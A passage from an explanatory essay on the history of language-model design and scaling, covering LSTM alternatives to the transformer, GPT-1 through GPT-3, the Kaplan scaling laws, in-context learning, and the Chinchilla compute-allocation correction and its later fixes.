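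The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. They used a single layer, though two layers did worse when they checked. Following older practice, they also let the LSTM's training signal reach back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage. But passages that short also contain little distant text for attention to use, so the experiment could understate the transformer's lead.

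The evidence is strongest that the gap grows with scale. Its size at the scale of GPT-3 or GPT-4 is a guess, but even the 77-fold gap at 2017 compute would have been expensive to close.

### Other designs that train in parallel

A 2017 LSTM poorly represents what researchers might have tried instead of the transformer. ConvS2S, which came out shortly before the transformer, used convolution to process all positions of a sentence at once. It beat GNMT on both language pairs, and on English to German it took less than half the compute. Vaswani and colleagues describe ConvS2S as one of several attempts to get rid of sequential computation, so other researchers were already working on the problem.

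A recurrent model can also be trained in parallel if its hidden state changes by a linear rule, $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. Two consecutive updates combine into a single update of the same form, so the computer can combine neighbouring pairs all at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 8,192 tokens this takes 13 rounds instead of 8,192 steps. State-space models such as Mamba (2023) work this way.

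The LSTM's update is not linear, so the trick does not apply directly. At Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues got around this in *ParaRNN* (2025) with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated correction. The program starts with a guess for all the hidden states, computes how far they are from satisfying the LSTM's update rule, replaces the rule with a linear approximation, and corrects every state in parallel. Three rounds of correction were enough. The method ran up to 665 times faster than processing the sequence in order, which gives an idea of how much time is lost to waiting.

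They used it to train an LSTM-like network with about 7 billion parameters. The network reached a perplexity of 9.16, better than the 9.55 of a transformer of similar size. The state-space model Mamba2 did best, with 8.62. The transformer still beat the LSTM-like network on some benchmarks, including one on working out what a pronoun refers to.

This seems to vindicate Gwern, but Danieli and colleagues had changed the LSTM substantially. In their version, each number in the hidden state depends on its own previous value but no longer on those of all the others, so the corrections take little compute. They also put this LSTM into a transformer in place of attention, kept the feed-forward blocks and the rest of the structure, and added parts from Mamba. The experiment suggests that attention is replaceable at this size. It doesn't show that the LSTMs of 2017 would have reached the same results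 if somebody had paid for larger ones.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, make a stronger claim for a redesigned LSTM. They did 672 training runs, with models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2 at every level of compute. The largest runs used almost a million times as much compute as the largest in the MIT experiment, so the xLSTM result doesn't depend on a comparable extrapolation. However, Beck and his co-author Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, so they had a strong incentive to tune their own design well.

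Beck and colleagues also offer a simple explanation. When both designs divide their compute optimally, models of equal size perform about equally well, but xLSTM needs less arithmetic to relate tokens to each other, so it can have more parameters for the same compute. Most of their runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which the attention grid requires a lot of computation.

Many recent models combine full attention with other kinds. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the open-weight models Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 use full attention in only a minority of their layers. The remaining layers either attend to a limited window of nearby tokens or use linear attention. Linear attention summarises everything so far in a fixed-size state, much as a recurrent network does (*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention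 Models*, 2026). Developers keep some full attention because a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long document, and any of those details may matter later. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives theoretical support for this, showing that even exponentially more linear layers than full ones bring only a marginal gain.

Gwern was probably right that attention was not the only way, but the plain LSTM was probably too inefficient to take its place on a similar schedule. The successful alternatives all train in parallel, and those that compete with transformers today borrow heavily from them. Nobody knows how soon they would have arrived without the transformer to learn from and compete with. It may not have taken long, since a simplified LSTM with the same kind of independent updates as Apple's already existed by 2018.

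### Does scale make such ideas easier to find?

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if a method's advantage grows with compute, people should find it harder to overlook as their computers get bigger. In its example, nobody has discovered the transformer by 2026, and then somebody tries one but implements it terribly. The result might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, but no one could miss the improvement.

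Suppose a first attempt at a transformer wastes four fifths of its compute. At the scale where the transformer's measured advantage is 7.9 times, this version would look 1.6 times better than a well-tuned LSTM, which a researcher could easily attribute to luck. At the scale where the advantage is 352 times, it would still look 70 times better. On this view, researchers with more compute need less talent for picking promising ideas, and Forethought concludes that governments could do little to hold back such discoveries while training runs kept growing.

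Gundlach and colleagues stress that a transformative idea can look modest at small scale, and that some ideas may even look harmful until somebody tries them with far more compute. The 2017 results contain something close to an example. On English-to-French translation, the base transformer scored 38.1, more than two points below ConvS2S, though it used only about a forty-fifth of the compute. Anyone who had tested only the base model might have dropped the idea.

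These positions are compatible, because an idea of this kind is hard to recognise until compute is plentiful, and then easy if someone tries it. Forethought's thought experiment is weaker on another point, because it assumes that the LSTM would not have improved. Without transformers, researchers would have kept improving recurrent and convolutional networks, and a transformer that arrived in 2026 might have had to compete with something like xLSTM. In that case the transformer would have had little or no advantage, and it would have mattered much less whether anyone found it.

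If larger budgets make good designs easier to spot, some of the apparent inventiveness in the historical record came from spending. The transformer fits this explanation only partly, because its inventors found it using eight-GPU machines and recognised its value immediately.

### What its inventors understood

Vaswani and colleagues had a clear explanation for why their design trained quickly. They counted the sequential steps and the distance between words, and both counts favoured attention. Other choices rested on guesses and trials. They divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because, they wrote, they "suspect" that large values hinder training. They chose eight heads after finding that a single head scored 0.9 points lower and that 32 heads also did slightly worse.

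"Attention Is All You Need" also briefly examined what the trained model had learned. Some attention heads connected a verb with a distant word that completed its meaning, and two appeared to link "its" to the noun it stood for. The paper presented this as a side benefit that might make models more interpretable. These findings didn't explain why adding more layers or making them larger should keep improving the model's language ability, and the paper didn't predict that it would.

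Noam Shazeer, who had proposed the scaled dot product and the multiple heads, was frank about this kind of ignorance three years later. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the feed-forward block. The usual version multiplies its input by a learned matrix and applies a simple function $\phi$ to the result. The new version also multiplies the input by another matrix and combines the two results number by number:

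$$\text{GLU}_\phi(x) = (Px) \odot \phi(Wx)$$

The extra factor works as a gate that can turn each number up or down. Shazeer made the block narrower so that the added matrix didn't increase parameters or compute. With the variant now called SwiGLU, the loss on filling in missing text fell from 1.677 to 1.636. He offered no explanation and jokingly attributed the gated blocks' success to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU still became a standard part of open language models because it worked.

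Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* that it was still unclear why gating helps, and they proposed a partial explanation. Gradient descent is slow when the loss changes steeply in some directions and very gradually in others, because steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress in the gradual ones. The condition number measures this imbalance, and the number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. Lyu and colleagues show that for $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, gating lowers the condition number from order $n/d$ to order $n/d^2$.

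The proof covers networks with two layers and random inputs, in a mathematical limit where training is unusually simple. In experiments with larger networks, including GPT-2, gating sped up learning but hardly changed how well a network applied what it had learned to new data. These results give a plausible explanation of why one component of the transformer helps it train faster, long after developers adopted that component.

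## GPT-2 and GPT-3 (2019 to 2020): a bet on size

A year after the transformer appeared, OpenAI trained one to predict the next token in a few thousand books. This model, GPT-1, took a month to train on eight GPUs. OpenAI then trained it briefly on labelled examples for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier results on most of the tasks OpenAI tried.

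OpenAI credited earlier work that had pretrained LSTMs in much the same way, and presented GPT-1 as evidence that a transformer could extend the approach to more kinds of task. The write-up ended with a list of next steps. One was to find out why pretraining helped, since OpenAI had several possible explanations but no experiments to choose between them. Another was to use more compute and data. OpenAI wrote that a single machine and about 5 gigabytes of text left "significant room for improvement".

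### What changed between the models

| | GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Longest passage, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training text | About 5 GB of books | 40 GB of web pages | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| Training compute, in petaflop/s-days | 0.96 | About 22 | 3,640 |
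| Hardware | 8 GPUs for a month | 32 Google TPU chips for a week | Part of a Microsoft GPU cluster |
| Cost of the training run | Not published | About 43,000 dollars | About 5 million dollars |

A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The GPT-1 figure is from OpenAI and is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate. The GPT-2 cost is from a note by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Willison (2026) republished. The GPT-3 cost is an estimate in *The Scaling Hypothesis* based on list prices for cloud computing, and it leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

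From GPT-2 to GPT-3, parameters grew about 115-fold and compute about 165-fold, while the design barely changed. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), describes the changes from GPT-1 in one paragraph. The researchers moved the step that keeps numbers in a stable range to the start of each block and added another after the last layer. They also made some starting parameters smaller in deeper networks, enlarged the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens, and used longer passages and larger batches.

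GPT-3 made even fewer changes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes "the same model and architecture as GPT-2", except that every other layer used sparser attention, in which each position attends to only some of the others. Other researchers had already published that kind of attention.

More of the new work went into the training text. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained a lot of unintelligible text, so they instead collected pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three points from other users. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues went back to Common Crawl but filtered 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled better sources. They also removed near-duplicates, and they trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half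 of the filtered Common Crawl.

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in both size and training text, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of size. But Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same mixture of text as GPT-3 and for the same 300 billion tokens. Most abilities they tested improved fairly smoothly with size.

### What ten times more compute buys

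In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published measurements of how loss depends on size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

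$N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that turn tokens into vectors), $D$ is the number of tokens, and $C$ is the compute in petaflop/s-days. Each formula applies when the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. For instance, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network shaped like GPT-2. But using a transformer did matter. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

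Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times more compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on less than twice as much data. GPT-3 followed this advice and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022.

Brown and colleagues then fitted a similar formula to their own models, the largest of which was GPT-3:

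$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

For GPT-3, $3{,}640^{-0.048}$ is 0.675, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.048}$, or 0.895, a reduction of about 10.5%.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 36.4 | 2.16 | 8.7 |
| 364 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 |

At GPT-3's level, ten times more compute lowers the perplexity from 5.7 to 4.7. Halving the loss would take nearly 1.9 million times more compute. Scaling was worthwhile only because small drops in loss brought large gains in ability.

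GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, though the comparison is approximate because the two losses come from different collections of text. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says the loss roughly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but those two figures are in different units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, so it is in bits. The 1.73 is in nats, which come from natural logarithms and are also the units of these formulas. One nat is 1.44 bits. In nats, GPT-2's loss was $\ln 10$, or 2.30, close to the 2.2 that the formula predicts for its compute. GPT-3's new abilities therefore came with a much smaller improvement in prediction than the essay suggests.

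The January formula had predicted this quite well. For GPT-3's compute, it gives a loss of roughly 1.8, although it was fitted to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude and found little or no departure from it.

Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero. They found that their formulas contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where the recommended amount of data became too small to support the predicted loss. They speculated that transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, though they thought their estimate of this point could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used about a third of that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 24 times the supposed limit, and it was far more capable than GPT-3, so the speculation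 was wrong.

They also said they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the laws, and called the dependence on model size and compute especially mysterious. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules, and hoped somebody would find a deeper theory like the molecular one that explains the gas law. Without such a theory, they wrote, it was hard to tell when to trust their formulas.

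### Conviction and capital

OpenAI raised the money for GPT-3 before it published any of these laws. In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, the non-profit set up a company that could take investment. OpenAI (2019) said it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. The non-profit kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that it would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", as Fortune (2019) reported.

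Microsoft had by then agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced in July that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together and that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Bass (2019) pointed out that Microsoft also gained a prominent cloud customer. If the estimate of 5 million dollars is about right, the final GPT-3 run cost half a percent of that investment.

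In early 2019, OpenAI had real but limited evidence that larger models would do better. It knew from GPT-1 that models that predicted text better usually did better on other tasks too. Radford and colleagues had trained GPT-2 in only four sizes, but found that performance improved steadily with size across tasks. Even the largest model still underfit its training text, meaning that it had not learned everything the text could teach it, so a larger one would probably do better.

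Other people drew the opposite conclusion from similar results. By early 2020 Microsoft had a model with 17 billion parameters, about twice the size of an earlier Nvidia model, but it scored only 1.5 points higher on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", quotes other researchers who inferred that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the Microsoft model by 8 points on the same test. Gwern, who was sympathetic to scaling, had also suspected from the models of 2019 and early 2020 that returns were starting to diminish.

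Sutskever's remark about missing data, compute and conviction referred to the earlier rise of deep learning, when the data was labelled examples. Gwern applied it to GPT-3. Google did not lack compute. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's chips, and Radford and colleagues thank several Google employees, including Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, for help with the training infrastructure. DeepMind had already been willing to use compute on a similar scale. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program it published in 2017, took about half as much compute as GPT-3, by OpenAI's estimate.

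Gwern, an outsider, guesses that Google Brain, the company's other large AI laboratory, preferred work that could soon improve products such as Google Translate. DeepMind kept to its module-by-module plan and, with Google's money behind it, had no reason to stake everything on one approach. OpenAI had fewer people and less money, so it could not have won by DeepMind's method, and an extreme bet on size was more attractive. Google had already trained a text model with 11 billion parameters in 2019, but none of OpenAI's rivals took the next tenfold step in size. Five months after GPT-3 came out, Gwern could find no comparable model larger than even Microsoft's.

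Training GPT-3, too, took engineering as well as money. At two bytes each, its 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of any GPU in the cluster. Brown and colleagues had to put different layers on different GPUs and also split single matrix multiplications between them, in a way that limited traffic between machines. They processed 3.2 million tokens before each update, a number they chose by measuring how much the gradient varied from one batch to the next. A bug left some of the test questions in the training text, and by the time they found it, training the model again would have cost too much. Instead, they estimated the effect on the results and marked or left out those that looked inflated.

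### One objective for many tasks

OpenAI arguably discovered that predicting text could replace separate training for each task. In 2018 most researchers still collected thousands of labelled examples for a task such as translation or answering questions. The two most ambitious attempts to train one system on many tasks had covered 10 and 17 tasks.

Radford and colleagues observed that a general system has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, since the right output for a French sentence depends on whether the user wants a translation or a summary. Other researchers had built the task into the network's design or its training algorithm. But one can also write the task, the input and the output one after another as ordinary text, so that a model can produce the output by predicting the rest of the text.

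Training on labelled examples in this format penalises errors only in the output, while ordinary text prediction penalises errors throughout the text. In this idealised setting, a model that predicted all of the text as well as possible would also perform the task as well as possible. It was unclear from theory alone whether gradient descent would get close to such a model. Early experiments suggested that large models could learn this way, though much more slowly than with labelled examples.

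Ordinary web pages contain accidental demonstrations of tasks such as translation. Radford and colleagues found sentences in their training text that quote someone in French and then give the English. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so helps it predict text.

The speculation turned out to be partly right. Without any training on particular tasks, GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction. When the researchers followed an article with "TL;DR:", which people online use to introduce a summary, GPT-2 wrote something like a summary, though by the usual measure it was barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It also translated French into English with a BLEU score of 11.5, about a third of what the best system trained without human-translated examples achieved. This surprised the researchers,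 because they had removed non-English pages from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to translate by putting a few pairs of English and French sentences before the one they wanted translated. Brown and colleagues made this technique, which they call in-context learning, the main subject of the GPT-3 paper. The model reads examples of a task in its input and continues the pattern. Its parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples when the user moves on to another task. For example, given the input "br!ea.d = bread, w;at!er = water, ch?ee,se =", a model trained only to predict text can continue with "cheese" if it has picked up from the first two cases that it should drop the punctuation.

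The table shows how three kinds of test responded to examples. GPT-3 had to answer the trivia questions from memory, without looking anything up.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

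GPT-2, also given examples in its input, had answered only 4.1% of the Natural Questions correctly. GPT-3 still did worse on them than a much smaller Google model with extra training for the task, which scored 36.6%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat that model by more than ten points.

The LAMBADA result shows how size and method interacted. The correct answer on this test is always the last word of a sentence, but a text predictor has no indication of that, so it may choose a word that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues addressed this by turning the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and showing the model several solved ones. The new format lowered their smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10. A researcher with only the small model would have concluded that the format was a bad idea. Using this format, their 2.7-billion-parameter version beat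 Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model. Better training text may explain part of that, but the format seems to have helped as much as a large increase in size would have.

GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Other researchers had designed special algorithms for this, with one training loop inside another, but GPT-3 had no such component and was trained on the same next-token prediction objective as GPT-1. OpenAI had seen traces of the ability in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if loss improved smoothly with size, learning from examples might too, and they describe GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. They had predicted the direction of the change, but not how well GPT-3 would do on any particular task.

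The researchers also could not say whether GPT-3 was learning a task afresh from the examples or recognising one it had already met in training. They used the term "in-context learning" to cover both. To make recognition less likely, they invented tasks, such as using a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition, and GPT-3 often succeeded. Even with examples, it did poorly on some other tests, including some of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another.

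### Whether the bet was an insight

OpenAI's belief in size was correct, and many capable researchers with access to the same published results did not share it. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that a belief like this can be a discovery. He said the most fundamental advance in deep learning was the realization that a large network trained in the standard way can do a great many things. Neither the network nor the training method was new, but he called the realization "a giant conceptual breakthrough" because people had missed it for a very long time, though everyone finds it obvious afterwards.

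Some people who hold correct beliefs are right by luck, so a correct belief isn't always an insight. Sutskever told Patel that in 2015 he was making aggressive predictions about deep learning that he perhaps believed only "50% on the inside", and that he had no specific idea how far it would go. When OpenAI changed its corporate form in 2019, its belief in scale rested on a handful of models and was still close to a hunch. By the time it released GPT-3, it had a formula, fitted to small models, that had roughly predicted the loss of a model more than a hundred times larger. Luck doesn't explain that prediction well. The scaling laws were an empirical discovery, even though earlier researchers, including a group at the Chinese company Baidu in 2017, had found similar power laws on a smaller scale.

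Other labs may have been able to make the same discovery as OpenAI. Sutskever guessed that if he, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born, the deep learning revolution would have come perhaps a year later, because cheaper computers would have made the experiments easy for somebody else. GPT-3 seems to fit this pattern. DeepMind published a larger language model, Gopher, in December 2021, though the lab had GPT-3's example to follow. OpenAI's conviction probably brought large language models forward by a year or a few years.

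GPT-2 and GPT-3 come close to what the no-insight reading predicts, with new abilities appearing as a nearly unchanged design got larger. OpenAI mostly added knowledge of which existing procedure was worth a much larger budget and how to run it on a cluster. That knowledge gave OpenAI a good estimate of GPT-3's loss, but as Sutskever also told Patel, getting from accurate next-word prediction to the ability to reason is "a whole separate challenge". Brown and colleagues found out what GPT-3 could do by training it and then testing it on more than two dozen datasets.

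## Chinchilla (2022): a mistake about how to spend compute

Along with its scaling laws, OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model and only a little on more text. OpenAI and other developers built large models this way. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (from the Israeli company AI21) and DeepMind's Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that these models were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

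### Dividing a fixed budget

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, so on a fixed compute budget, doubling $N$ halves $D$. For example, 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 17 billion. A model that is too small can't capture all the useful patterns in the text, and one that is too large gets too little training to adjust its parameters well.

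To find the best division, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They analysed the results in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

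$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. The best division is the one at which moving a little compute from parameters to text, or back, no longer lowers the loss. That happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, and combining this with $C = 6ND$ gives

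$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, model size and text should both grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave model-size exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, while OpenAI's was 0.73. For 100 times more compute, DeepMind's results imply a model about 10 times larger trained on 10 times more text, while OpenAI's rule implies a model 29 times larger trained on only 3.5 times more.

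### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind tested its result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute budget as Gopher. The table compares the two models. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a varied set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The penalties are calculated from the formula using the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which are $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

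| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute, from $6ND$ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss from the formula | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
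| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, so making it bigger would hardly have helped. MT-NLG took 1.7 times as much compute as Gopher, and the formula predicts a loss only 0.005 lower. It predicts a drop five times as large for Chinchilla, which took about two thirds of MT-NLG's compute. Once trained, Chinchilla also needs only a quarter as much compute as Gopher to process each token.

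Chinchilla's MMLU score beat the average prediction of a group of competitive forecasters, who had expected the best model to reach 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later.

Some of the improvement came from changes other than the new division of compute. DeepMind also switched to a better version of the training algorithm and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and together these changes clearly helped in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of size. Using the same training settings and 10²¹ FLOP for each, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 4.7-billion-parameter model, roughly the size OpenAI's rule recommended, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the size their own analysis recommended. The smaller model finished with a lower loss.

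### Why OpenAI's advice was wrong

Two groups explained the error in 2024. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reproduced OpenAI's procedure with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then fixed one problem at a time. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed on one of the paper's two datasets.

| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
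| OpenAI's original procedure | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay of the step size to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune batch size and step size for each model | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute count. This hardly matters for a large model, but the layer accounts for up to 90% of the compute in the smallest ones. As models got bigger, the compute OpenAI counted grew faster than the total, so the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it really did.

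Warmup is the period at the start of training when the size of the steps gradually increases from nearly zero. OpenAI used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models on small budgets had to process extra text to get through it. This inflated the amount of text they seemed to need, so the need for text appeared to grow slowly as budgets rose.

OpenAI also used batches of about half a million tokens for models of all sizes, so the smallest were updated only a few hundred times. Its researchers adjusted for this, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size but restored the other two errors, they got 0.72.

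Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI had excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. In DeepMind's family of models, these make up half of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters, but only about 0.2% in one with 100 billion. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate training runs at OpenAI's model sizes, without counting the embedding parameters. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used. The two groups disagree about how much the warmup contributed, but both confirm DeepMind's result.

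DeepMind had corrected the mistake without knowing what caused it. It had instead blamed OpenAI's use of one schedule for reducing the step size in all its runs, which made short runs look worse than they should. Porian and colleagues found that fixing this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached 0.50 without reducing the step size at all.

The errors also partly offset each other. The long warmup and large batches made small models' losses too high, while the missing layer made their compute look too low. In the reproduction, the curve of best loss against compute was almost the same before and after the corrections. This may help explain how OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss fairly well and still give bad advice about its size.

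### A mistake in the correction

DeepMind's analysis also contained an error. Its third method implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, which the other two methods supported. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to check the third method's fit but did not have the data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot.

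They found that the published formula fitted these points badly. The reported range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow. Such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the cause was averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made the fit even worse. With the corrected constants, the third method also gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

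### How much compute it saved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that DeepMind's rule cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time. The study also found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so Epoch AI describes the same gain as 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress.

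Gundlach and colleagues calculated how the gain varies with compute, assuming that developers would otherwise have followed OpenAI's rule exactly. They got a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. But they used DeepMind's original, rounded constants, so the last column of the table shows the results with the corrected ones.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under OpenAI's rule | Tokens under OpenAI's rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
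|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 510 billion | 100 billion | 11 times | 5.4 times |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 11 trillion | 320 billion | 64 times | 22 times |

At 10²⁰ FLOP, near the upper end of what OpenAI had studied, following the bad advice wasted almost no compute. The waste became large only when developers applied the advice to much larger runs.

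But developers did not follow the rule exactly. GPT-3 had about a third of the parameters in the table and three times the tokens. By the corrected formula, GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much compute as a run with a better split between parameters and tokens would have needed to reach the same loss, and Gopher used twice as much. The lower end of the two-to-four range therefore seems closest to the mistake's effect in practice.

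With compute growing fivefold a year, a two- to fourfold gain equals five to ten months of growth. This fits the no-insight reading, in which a somewhat larger budget would have made up for the loss. The last row of the table fits the ideas reading better, because a company still following the old rule would have wasted about 95% of a budget like GPT-4's. But it is hard to believe that anyone would have trained an 11-trillion-parameter model on barely more text than GPT-3 used without first testing the alternative.

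### Why developers now exceed the ratio

Few developers aim for 20 tokens per parameter today. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveyed 257 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Among models that use their whole network on each token, the median was 210 tokens per parameter for those with 10 to 100 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and about 6,800 for those with fewer than 1 billion. Models that use only part of their network on each token had a median of 1,640 tokens per parameter, counting only the parameters used on each token.

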